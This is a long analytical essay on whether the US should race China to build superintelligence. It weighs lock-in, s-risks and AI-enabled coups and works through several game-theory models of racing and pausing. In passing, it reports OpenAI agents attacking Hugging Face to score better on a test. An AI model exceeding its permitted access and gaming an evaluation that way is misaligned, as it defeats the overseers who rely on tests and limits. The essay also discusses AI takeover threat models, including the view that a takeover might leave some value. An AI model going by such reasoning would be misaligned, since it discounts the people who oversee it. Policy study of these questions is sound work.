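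A Chinese-controlled superintelligence could bring both. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) notes that totalitarian states have usually fallen to war, resistance or a failed succession. AI could protect a regime against all three by providing a decisive military advantage, finding dissidents before they organized, and carrying the regime's ideology and aims forward after its founder died. If the Party dominated the rest of the world, its officials would also have no freer country to envy.

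Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. A highly simplified calculation by 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Both figures include the chance that no regime ever dominates the world, whereas L depends on what happens if one does. If there were a 2% chance that some regime came to dominate the world, and half of such regimes lasted, the overall risk would be only 1%, but Chinese control, if it happened, would have a 50% chance of being permanent.

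Caplan also warned that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considered a greater threat. His warning is a reason to design any worldwide halt to AI development carefully. A treaty that two rival governments enforce against each other carries much less risk of totalitarianism than a single authority with its own inspectors and weapons.

Karnofsky has written that AI could lead to "lock-in", meaning societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls this one of the weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important in history, and describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". A regime might split over how to interpret its founder's ideology, or its leaders might change their minds.

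For someone who cares mostly about the distant future, the chance that a Chinese regime would be permanent matters nearly as much as how bad it would be. Suppose L would be 0.8 if the regime were permanent, but the chance of that is one in four. If the regime would otherwise give way to a future about as good as the American one, the overall L is 0.2.

### Would a secure ruler need less repression?

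The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that the Chinese Communist Party's worst habits might matter less in the long run. It takes the fairly utilitarian view that freedom matters mainly because it makes lives go better. A government that nobody can overthrow has less to fear from protest. If everyone knew that tiny drones could disable anybody who attempted violence, the police might no longer care much about what people said. The author tentatively expects slightly more personal freedom than Chinese people have today. However, he or she concedes that entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control, and that free speech may not be worth much if it can't change anything.

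Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) gives a reason to doubt this. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and he argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. In his view, they used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler with that aim has no reason to stop once rebellion becomes impossible, and superintelligence would give that ruler much better tools for changing people.

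It is unclear how much of that ambition remains in today's Communist Party. By Caplan's own account, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. But there are signs that Xi Jinping still wants to remake people. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion that Tomás B. started in April 2025, pointed to the police state in Xinjiang and Xi's campaigns against video games and boy bands. Xi also tells young people that hardship builds character. The campaigns against entertainment are far milder than Mao's methods, but they suggest that the government wants more than to stay in power.

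The essay also argues that repression might matter less because there would be few people left to persecute. It predicts that nearly everyone in a distant Chinese-controlled future would be culturally Han Chinese, partly because the Party may have assimilated its minorities by force. This argument makes sense if only the welfare of the people who exist at the time matters. Anyone who thinks destroying a culture is a loss in itself should value Chinese control less.

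Davidson argues more generally that absolute rulers might improve. Ruthless people often harm others because it helps them get ahead, and someone who already rules the world and has unlimited wealth has less to gain from it. But some people also harm others out of sadism or revenge, and absolute power would make that easier.

Foreigners might escape Chinese rule altogether. *China derangement syndrome* separates the fear that China would overthrow Western governments from the worry that it would make its own regime impossible to overthrow. The essay calls the first unfounded, because China has apparently never attacked a country it doesn't border. This is only weak evidence about what China would do with superintelligence, since it has never been able to conquer distant countries easily. If the essay is right, though, we should mainly lower our estimate of the probability of Chinese control,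 rather than of L. Chinese-controlled superintelligence, as defined here, includes lasting power over other countries, which China wouldn't gain if it used superintelligence only to secure its regime at home.

### A comfortable future that stops improving

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* is fairly optimistic about material life. Central planning has usually produced less innovation than markets, but a superintelligence might process information well enough for planning to compete with markets, and it would probably avoid disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward.

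The author mainly worries that moral progress would stop. In recent centuries people have come to care much more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and the author thinks most of this progress began in the West. If the best possible future would seem strange to everyone alive today, people will need the freedom to discover it through debate. A few Party leaders with permanent power would be unlikely to allow that, especially if they considered Xi's ideas final. The difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous, particularly if people or digital minds spread through space.

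Some of the evidence for this is thin. The author mentions that Chinese people gave 0.03% of GDP to charity, the least among 24 major countries, while Americans gave 1.44%, but puts little weight on this because the two countries' cultures and economies are so different. The author also admits that America's factory farms are a reason to doubt it would protect animals.

Taiwan is a better comparison, because it shares much of China's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions. The essay finds that Taiwan does much better than the mainland on liberalism, pluralism and new moral ideas, and concludes that the problem is the Party's system of government rather than Chinese values. A 2011 study described in Tomás B.'s discussion supports this. The political scientist Christian Welzel used surveys from 87 countries to study support for values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and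 free expression. Japan ranked above the United States and Britain, and the difference between Asia and the West disappeared once he controlled for education and access to knowledge. So the case for a high L has to be based on what a permanent one-party state would do, not just on a claim that Chinese people have worse values.

Readers of the essay also doubted that a future that began in the West would stay open. One thought Western government might not survive human-level AI, and that small groups with their own AI and computing power could break away into space colonies and make whatever laws they liked. The same reader argued that copies of a single AI would do most of the economy's thinking because that would be efficient, leaving much less disagreement about values than today. If that is right, American control would produce less of the moral progress that the essay values, and L would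 be lower.

### What a misaligned takeover would leave

The simplest argument for a low L is that people would survive Chinese control, while a misaligned takeover might kill everyone. A commenter on Davidson's essay thought almost nothing was as bad as extinction, because survivors of even a terrible dictatorship would always have some chance of changing it. A permanent regime might remove most of that chance, but people could still fall in love, raise children and enjoy their work.

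Another commenter questioned whether most people would survive a dictator with that much power. Past conquerors needed soldiers and workers, so they had to keep some people alive and reasonably loyal. A ruler with superintelligence could use AIs instead. The first commenter replied that most of what powerful people want beyond physical comfort, whether love or submission, has to come from other humans. That seems more likely to be true of a political party that wants to govern a great nation than of a lone tyrant, but neither commenter could cite a precedent, because every ruler so far has needed other people's cooperation.

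In the essay, which the research group Forethought published in 2025, Davidson himself leans toward nearly the opposite view, that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person or small group. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AI to be kind and honest, and can monitor it far more closely than anyone monitors a child. Someone who would seize the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless. And an AI capable enough to take over would be less likely to ruin the future by a stupid mistake.

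If a takeover would leave something of value, it should no longer be worth 0 on the scale. With a value of T for takeover, the formula becomes

L = (A − C) / (A − T)

For someone who values American control at 0.9 and Chinese control at 0.3, raising T from 0 to 0.2 raises L from 0.67 to 0.86. If T is 0.4, L rises above 1, to 1.2, because this person thinks a misaligned AI would run the world better than the Party would. Raising T can therefore favor racing even if the person's opinion of China stays the same.

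But a successful takeover would be evidence that training had failed. Davidson accepted this, but hoped that developers might fail to make an AI obedient and still give it decent values. He also expected AI to learn increasingly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Evan Hubinger replied in the LessWrong comments that Davidson's conclusion holds if alignment is easy but not if it is hard, because the failures that led an AI to seize power would also make its values worse. OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test, look more like the AI Davidson worried about than the decent one he hoped for, which is a reason to keep T low.

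His argument about ruthless people also applies less directly to China's leaders than to someone who carries out a coup. A general secretary has to be ambitious, but needn't have set out to rule the world. The argument applies fully to an American who uses AI to seize power.

### Futures worse than extinction

80,000 Hours says a permanent dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse. This could be true if a regime tortured dissidents forever, or created vast numbers of digital minds and made them suffer. Researchers call such outcomes s-risks, short for suffering risks.

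The philosopher Roger Crisp gives a general reason to take this possibility seriously. BioEdge (2025) reports his suggestion that people may consider extinction so bad partly because they don't appreciate how awful extreme agony is. If enough agony outweighs any amount of happiness, a future that is pleasant for nearly everyone could still be worse than extinction. But the same would be true of many American-controlled futures. If American control were also worse than a takeover, the formula would not work, because it assumes that American control is better.

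L can exceed 1 even for someone who expects Chinese control to be tolerable. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 5% chance of causing so much suffering that it is worth −10. Its average value is then slightly below zero. If American control is worth 0.9, the 5% chance raises L from 0.44 to just over 1. This may explain why some people who say that extinction worries them most still badly want China to lose. A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* suspected that such people were half-consciously thinking about s-risks and considered that fear legitimate, but didn't expect the US government to behave well with godlike power either.

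There is very little evidence about which country would be more likely to cause extreme suffering. One reader of *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* objected that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. Another had helped run a survey that asked, for example, whether respondents would create a system to make people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. Between 16% and 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements, compared with 10–14% of Americans. The researchers had already excluded nearly two thirds of the sample, mostly for careless or inconsistent answers, and another reader suspected that the remaining Chinese answers were still less reliable. It is probably more worrying that at least a tenth of respondents in each country gave these answers, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might agree with them.

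### What the United States would do with it

Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, started the discussion by asking whether anyone had justified the assumption that human-level AI would be better under the US government than under China's. Many replies argued that American courts and elections limit what leaders can do, that journalists and nonprofits can expose abuses, and that these institutions might stop someone who tried to seize power with an early AI system. One commenter thought the world would be less likely to hear about accidents or reckless decisions in China because the state controls the media, and cited its suppression of information about the origins of COVID. A critic replied that the leading AI labs publish little in either country.

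Another advantage is elections, which might give Americans one or two chances to replace their leaders between the first human-level AI and the point when someone's power becomes permanent. One commenter thought that if AI destroyed most people's jobs, voters could move the country quickly toward a basic income for everyone. Another expected China to share the wealth from AI more fairly, since American workers have gained little from decades of growth. But Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and Chinese citizens couldn't vote him out if he refused to share. How much elections help depends on timing, since the next American presidential election isn't until November 2028.

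A skeptic in the same discussion thought that superintelligence would destroy the institutions meant to control it, because whoever had it would gain a decisive advantage over everybody else in their country, including judges and voters. Another participant replied that a company couldn't do this in secret, because it would need a team of researchers willing to commit a dangerous crime, any of whom could expose the plan. But AI systems might soon do the research, and an executive could order them to make later systems secretly loyal without telling any human colleague.

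In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes three ways such a coup might happen. Plotters could take over armed forces that depend on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled army, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. AI makes all three easier because machines could replace the people who might refuse to cooperate.

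In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. That figure is a useful trial value for the chance that American control of superintelligence would end in a coup, though the two aren't the same. Suppose accountable American control is worth 0.9, while an American dictatorship and Chinese control are each worth 0.3.

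| Chance that American control ends in dictatorship | Average value of American control | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A 10% chance of an American dictatorship barely changes L. L falls to 40% only for someone who puts that chance at about two in three. Moderate distrust of American leaders is therefore a weak reason to be indifferent about who wins.

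The risk of an American dictatorship may be a better reason not to race. A secret crash program would give fewer people control of superintelligence and leave Congress and the courts less time to react. If racing makes an American dictatorship more likely, American control is worth less under racing than under slowing. The formula doesn't account for this. In the first example, where racing gave a 70% chance of American control and slowing gave 45%, this person should normally race. But if racing raised the chance that American control ended in dictatorship from zero to a third, slowing would be very slightly better.

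American institutions matter less to people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections and get much weaker protection from American courts. Several commenters admitted that the usual argument appeals mostly to Americans and their allies, and one thought it had become less convincing now that the United States was less committed to the international order it had built. Another pointed out that Americans tend to think their values are right for everyone, so an American superintelligence might try to reform foreigners, while a Chinese one might let them live however they liked as long as they posed no threat. A Kenyan who found that argument convincing could reasonably have a much lower L than a Texan who agreed about everything else.

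### Whose lives count

L also depends on whose lives a person counts. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will be alive over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who might ever be born.

Counting more people makes extinction a much bigger loss, but it doesn't necessarily change L, because it can make permanent Chinese control a bigger loss too. The effect on L depends on whether the Party's rule would harm as many generations as extinction would. The table uses Karnofsky's numbers and assumes that an AI takeover kills everyone.

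| Who counts | How long Chinese control lasts | Each life under Chinese control, compared with American control | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | The rest of their lives | A fifth worse | 0.2 |
| Everyone who might ever live | Ten generations | A fifth worse | About 0.00000003 |
| Everyone who might ever live | Forever | A fifth worse | 0.2 |
| Everyone who might ever live | Forever | A tenth as good | 0.9 |

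Someone who cares mainly about people alive now can mostly ignore the debate about lock-in. Their L depends on how they and their children would live, and a Chinese superintelligence might still cure their diseases and make them rich. For someone who also counts all future generations, ten generations of bad government would matter almost nothing compared with extinction, but a permanent regime that prevented moral progress could be nearly as bad as extinction.

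People who value democracy or human rights for their own sake will put L higher in most of these rows. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* acknowledges that Chinese control looks considerably worse from that point of view, even if people's lives would be equally pleasant.

On the table's figures, someone who counts every generation should have a lower L than someone who counts only the living, unless they think the regime has a fairly good chance of lasting forever. People who write about the distant future often mention permanent dictatorship as a reason to beat China. If the only possibilities are the second row and the last, a 10% chance of permanence gives an L of 0.09. The break-even point in the first example was 17%, so someone who counts every generation should race only if they put the chance of permanence above about 19%.

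## How far the prescription moves when the weights change

Several people have published fuller models of this choice than the break-even formula. Racing is the better option in some, while in others both countries would do better to hold back. A few inputs explain most of the disagreement, and fairly small changes to them often reverse a model's result.

### A simulation that favors racing

In July 2024 a forum writer who was tired of vague arguments about pausing AI wrote a computer simulation, and was surprised when it favored racing. The simulation compares a race between the United States and China to build "transformative AI", a looser term than superintelligence, with a world in which the United States drops out and China builds it alone. It scores extinction as 0 and a future in which a multinational project builds the AI without disaster as 1.

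| Who builds the AI | Risk of doom | Value if doom is avoided | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| A multinational project | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

The United States wins some of the simulated races and loses others, so the value of racing lies between the first two rows. Racing scored 0.754 in the simulation, and not racing scored 0.722. The simulation uses a wide range for each input, but the ranges don't affect the comparison much. Simple arithmetic on the average risks and values is enough to reproduce the scores.

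Working backward from the scores also shows why racing came out ahead. Its score of 0.754 implies that the United States wins about 53% of the races. The total risk of doom at that rate is 14.7%, compared with 15% without racing, so racing slightly reduces misalignment risk. The simulation assumes that haste raises China's risk from 15% to 20%, but it also assumes that American developers are much more careful than Chinese ones, and the two effects almost cancel.

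This leaves out the central trade-off by assuming that slowing down adds no safety. With the values in the table, L is only about 0.11 to 0.16, which would normally favor slowing down, but racing still comes out ahead because it doesn't reduce safety.

The author chose the risks to represent a typical reader, but in the comments gave personal estimates of about 60% for doom, mostly assuming a race, and 45% without one. Using those estimates in the simulation and changing nothing else lowers racing to about 0.35 and not racing to 0.47. The gap is more than three times as large as the original and favors not racing instead of racing.

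One reader thought this kind of exercise gave false precision, and that people might as well rank the possible futures from best to worst. The author replied that a ranking isn't enough to choose a policy, because the choice also depends on how likely each future is. I think the author is right, since nobody could have found the missing trade-off in a ranking.

### What readers wanted to change

The simulation assumes that if the United States doesn't race, China is certain to build the AI first. A reader objected that each country speeds up partly because the other does, so China might well slow down too. The United States might then still win some of the time. By our calculation, slowing down would be the better policy if the United States won more than about a quarter of the time, assuming an American victory carried the same 10% risk and had the same value as before.

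The same reader thought that China without a rival might be safer than the United States in a hurry, because racing is so bad for safety. That would put the risk from China alone below 10%. The result reverses once this risk falls from 15% to about 11%, and nobody knows the risk to within 4 points.

Another objection helps the case for racing. The simulation originally drew the two countries' dates independently from very wide ranges, with China's range one year later. In one run the United States might succeed in 2035 and China in 2060, and in another the reverse. But if AI is hard to build, it will probably be hard for both countries, so the reader suggested setting China's date one year after America's, give or take about a year.

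With that change, we calculate that the United States would win about 84% of races and that racing would score 0.82. Slowing would then be better only if a slower United States won about three quarters of the time, instead of one quarter. The author later linked the two dates and reported that the scores barely changed. That is hard to reconcile with our figure unless the link was much looser than the reader proposed.

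A long lead therefore strengthens the case for racing if the alternative is to drop out, but weakens it if the leader could slow down and still win.

### What an international project adds

The simulation also lets the United States leave the race and try to persuade China to join a multinational project. If the attempt fails, China builds the AI alone. With a 10% chance of success, this policy scores 0.748, slightly less than racing. With a 20% chance, it scores 0.774, more than racing. The author tried only these two probabilities and concluded that 20% was enough, but the break-even probability is about 12%.

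That difference matters because the simulation is part of an imaginary conversation in which one speaker finds 10% believable and 20% too high, and so could easily accept 12%.

We can change the inputs to see how far the required chance moves.

| Assumption | Racing | Failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation's own inputs | 0.754 | 0.722 | About 12% |
| The project's long delay costs 0.05 | 0.754 | 0.722 | About 15% |
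| The United States would win 84% of races | 0.82 | 0.722 | About 38% |
| After a failure, the United States resumes racing but has lost half the benefit | 0.754 | 0.738 | About 7% |
| After a failure, it resumes racing at no cost | 0.754 | 0.754 | Any chance at all |
| The author's personal estimates of doom | 0.35 | 0.47 | None |

The second row is included because the author expected the project to take about 20 years longer than an American race but didn't count the people who would die in that time. The third row is the most awkward for supporters of a deal, because the better America's chances of winning, the more it gives up by leaving the race to negotiate.

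Several readers said that supporters of a pause don't want to leave the race in this sense. One wanted the United States to pause to find out whether China would cooperate, and to resume if it wouldn't. Another favored an international project but saw no conflict between proposing one and racing until China signed, and added that China would have less reason to cooperate if it knew the United States wouldn't compete. These readers are describing the fourth and fifth rows, where even a fairly unlikely agreement is worth seeking.

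All but the last of these rows depend heavily on the project's 2% risk. The author suspected that alignment depends mostly on how hard the problem is and only a little on effort. A reader pointed out that this assumes races do little harm, since the usual objection to them is that they reward developers who put less effort into alignment. The author answered that the project cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, so effort matters quite a lot in the simulation. If the project's risk were 15%, the same as China's, the required chance would rise from 12% to about 25%.

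### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The simulation treats China's behavior as fixed. Game theory covers what each country should do for every choice the other might make, and whether an agreement between them could last.

Supporters of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the race is often a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but catching it takes both of them, so each should hunt it only if they trust the other to do the same.

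The argument needs only three quantities. W is the gain from winning the race with an aligned AI, D is the size of the loss from doom, and P is the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If neither country builds, both get 0. Suppose they have agreed to pause and one of them considers cheating. It wins if it keeps control and suffers doom if it doesn't, so on average cheating is worth

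(1 − P) × W − P × D

The pause is stable when this is less than 0, which happens when

P > W / (W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, P(doom) has to exceed 50% to justify slowing down. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash's threshold of well over 50% therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks winning would be at least as good as doom would be bad.

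If takeover is worth 0 and American control is worth 1, then under the formula a mutual pause is stable for the United States when P(doom) exceeds 1 minus the value of the pause. Someone who values a lasting pause at 0.9 should keep to it if P(doom) is above 10%. Someone who values it at only 0.5, because they would find a world without superintelligence disappointing, should cheat unless P(doom) is above 50%.

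The threshold doesn't depend on the harm of losing to a rival, because a country that breaks a mutual pause is the only one building and so can't lose the race. This is surprising, since fear of losing is the main reason people give for racing. But the harm of losing still determines what a country should do if its rival builds. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one country when W is 1, D is 9, losing is as bad as winning is good, and the two countries are equally likely to win a race.

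| P(doom) | Neither builds | Only this country builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 15% | 0 | −0.50 | −1.35 | −2.20 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15%, the country loses 0.50 by cheating on a pause, but if the rival builds, the country loses 0.85 more by pausing than by joining the race. It should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

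If losing is as bad as winning is good, then at a P(doom) of 15% a country should pause if it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that its rival will. At a P(doom) of 50%, an 11% chance would be enough. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, and P(doom) were still 15%, the country would need to be 77% sure. A person who greatly fears Chinese control can therefore agree that a mutual pause would be stable and still refuse to rely on one.

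One reader of the essay questioned two of its assumptions. The reader thought winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. If winning is twice as good as doom is bad, a pause is stable only when P(doom) is above 67%. The reader also pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging has a personal reason to hurry. The author doubted that government leaders think about this, though heads of AI companies might.

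The other assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause doom. In a reply to a reader, the author noted that if the loser's AI could escape too, a country might do best to pause even against a rival that was certain to build. By our calculation, if both countries build and each system has an independent 15% chance of escaping, the risk of doom is about 28%, compared with 15% if only the rival builds. Racing against such a rival therefore adds misalignment risk, which it didn't in the essay's main model. With D at 9, pausing becomes the better response once the risk from each system is above about 11%.

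Earlier work reached similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race a trust dilemma. It argues that the beliefs that might motivate a race (that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first) also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) starts from a prisoner's dilemma but finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the gain from moving first. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

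### When it pays to break an agreement

Each country also has to consider how quickly the other would catch it cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a treaty that relies on AI chips with built-in devices that can prove how the chips have been used. In their model, an agreement breaks down as soon as one country catches the other cheating. Both then race, but the cheater has a head start.

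Aarne and Petrie give cooperation a value of 1 and both doom and defeat by the rival a value of 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%, a country should cheat only if its head start gives it at least a 74% chance of winning the race. They think good monitoring would make such a large advantage very unlikely, but they warn that the result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough at the same P(doom), though the required chance rises to about 75% if P(doom) is one third.

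An L of 1 treats defeat by a rival as equal to doom. Aarne and Petrie say this is likely unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. They expect a more realistic value to make cheating somewhat more tempting. We can estimate how much more tempting, keeping the value of winning at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%.

| Value of defeat | L | Chance of winning that makes cheating worthwhile |
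|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as doom) | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 44% |

In the last row, the agreement fails even if the cheater gains no head start, because an even chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile. A low L usually favors slowing down, but here it has the opposite effect, because countries that fear defeat less have less reason to avoid starting a race.

The table keeps P(doom) fixed, but people with a low L often have a high P(doom). At a P(doom) of one third, even the country in the last row would need about a 100% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile.

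### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their model, in which two countries each choose to race or pause. Pausing means developing superintelligence as safely as possible rather than giving it up, so one country still builds it eventually even if both pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that wins by racing runs the 15% risk of losing control.

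They find four kinds of outcome, which they call worlds:

- In **Preemption**, both countries race, even if each knows that this is dangerous.
- In **Trust**, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. This is the stag hunt.
- In **Safe Harmony**, both countries pause.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

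Which world the countries are in depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leader is, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues express their thresholds in terms of how bad a catastrophe would be. We converted them to L for a winner-takes-all race with their lower level of uncertainty, assuming both countries have the same L.

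| L | The countries are level | The leader would win 90% of the time if both chose the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Both pause | Both pause |
| 0.10 to 0.21 | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| 0.21 to 0.39 | Depends on trust | The leader pauses, the other races |
| 0.39 to 0.51 | Both race | The leader pauses, the other races |
| Above 0.51 | Both race | Both race |

Goldstein and Salib argued that two level competitors have the best reason to call off a race. The table only partly supports this. Level countries can agree to pause at a higher L than unequal ones, up to 0.39 instead of 0.21, but only if they trust each other. Trust matters less when one country has a large lead, because the leader can safely pause whatever its rival does. The same reasoning supports slowing within the lead.

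If the United States leads and L is 0.3, the model favors an American pause even though China would race. The United States would still win about two thirds of the time. Pausing would make Chinese control more likely than if both raced, but at that L the lower risk of an AI takeover outweighs the increase.

These results also depend on the assumption that a pause removes all the risk. If a country that paused still had a 10% chance of losing control, two evenly matched countries would have to race at any L above 0.14, rather than above 0.39. They would be sure to pause only if L were below about 0.03. A pessimist who thinks a pause would achieve little should therefore expect Preemption, even though the total risk would be higher than Roussel and colleagues assume.

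Raising the risk of racing to 30% strengthens the case for a mutual pause but weakens the case for pausing alone. In the model, safety slows a country down, so a country that takes twice the risk also gets twice the boost. For evenly matched countries, a mutual pause becomes possible at any L up to 0.63, but pausing while the other races makes sense only at an L below about 0.045.

Uncertainty about the technology favors pausing, because nobody can be sure that a sprint would win. At the higher of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues show, countries tied in the race can agree to pause at any L up to 0.57, and should pause even without trust if L is below 0.32. This effect may weaken as superintelligence gets closer, because countries will probably learn what it takes to build it.

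Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, which would move the world toward a stable pause. They cite open letters, polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. That evidence shows growing concern, but many of the people who signed or answered may have come to think that disaster is more likely, not that it would be worse, and the model keeps the probability of disaster fixed at 15%.

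The model also leaves out the policy that Amodei recommends. Each country can only race or pause completely. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a country continues to develop AI but puts more effort into safety. They expect this to be the best choice only under very specific circumstances.

### Why a bigger catastrophe might deter nobody

In the models discussed so far, countries hold back if a catastrophe would be bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that countries would race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. The first country to deploy human-level AI takes the whole prize, but if the AI escapes, both countries suffer equally. When a country compares going first with going second, the harm from a catastrophe counts equally against both options and cancels out.

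Suppose, using our own numbers, that an aligned system would add 3 to the payoff of the country that deployed it and nothing to the other's. Deploying a system lowers that country's payoff by 1, the system has an 85% chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 20.

- The first country to deploy gets 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 20 − 1, which is −1.45.
- The other country gets −0.15 × 20, which is −3.

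Both expect to lose, but going first is better by 1.55. If the loss from the catastrophe were 40 instead of 20, the first to go would expect −4.45 and the other −6, which is the same 1.55 advantage. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where a country deploys a system even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. In the example, the region covers any prize worth between about 1.2 and 4.7. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the loss doubles, the upper limit rises to 8.2.

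Tan's model and the stag hunt agree about part of the problem, although their conclusions seem to contradict each other. In the stag-hunt table, a country that expects its rival to build should also build, however bad doom would be. At a P(doom) of 15%, the risk of doom lowers that country's payoff by 1.35 whether or not it builds, so the risk cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. The models differ because the stag hunt includes an outcome in which neither country builds, while Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if this country doesn't.

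Tan states this assumption openly. Tan writes that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race begins, when each side can still choose to cooperate. Tan instead models a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". So they disagree mainly about whether the United States can still influence what China does.

I don't think the evidence about China's plans and chip supply justifies assuming either that China will sprint or that it will hold back. If China continues at its present pace, the United States can wait as long as its lead lasts without China deploying first. Tan similarly accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the pressure to go first and concentrate on safety. The pressure would return once the rival got close.

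The cancellation also depends on the risk being the same whoever goes first. If a country believes it is more careful than its rival, the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and says it can make the people who worry most about disaster race the fastest.

The premium can also be negative. Suppose that in our example the rival would take more care if nobody was pressing it, raising the chance that its system is aligned from 85% to 90%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 20, going first is still better, but only by 0.55. At a loss of 40, waiting is better by 0.45. The size of the catastrophe matters again once waiting makes it less likely, because racing then adds misalignment risk. The simulation also set this added risk to almost zero.

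Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to do little to slow a race. It would persuade countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that wouldn't change their decisions. The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this prediction. It didn't persuade the American government to slow down, but it did help change Amodei's mind. A warning shot can also change how likely people think misalignment is and whether they think their rivals are frightened too. Believing that rivals are frightened could turn a race that nobody can stop into a stag hunt, in which each side is willing to slow down if it expects the others to.

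Tan suggests that nations share the prize. If the loser of the race got half of it, neither country would gain by going first. In the example, the loser would need about 43% for the countries to wait until deployment was worth the risk to both of them together, and about 46% if the loss from a catastrophe were 40. On our scale, sharing the prize lowers L. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China something similar after an American victory, though with peaceful benefits rather than nearly half of everything.

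Tan also considers making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice each country's loss from a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

### When each side can respond

The game models above each involve one big decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two competitors change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced competitor is ahead of it, a disaster can permanently end both competitors' profits. As in Tan's model, the disaster hurts both, but here a higher risk makes restraint easier.

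If the risk is low, both countries race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety research can last. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. If the risk is high, restraint remains stable but racing without limit does not. A leader could then gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did, because the danger comes from the most advanced system, which the leader controls until the rival catches up. A country that is ahead can therefore reduce the risk by slowing down, whereas in Tan's model waiting achieves nothing.

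Faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain, because competitors gain less by racing ahead of it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a competitor gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from its rival's. If safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, restraint can last only when the disaster rate is at least 0.5 in the model's units. If it moves at nine tenths of the top speed, a rate of 0.1 is enough.

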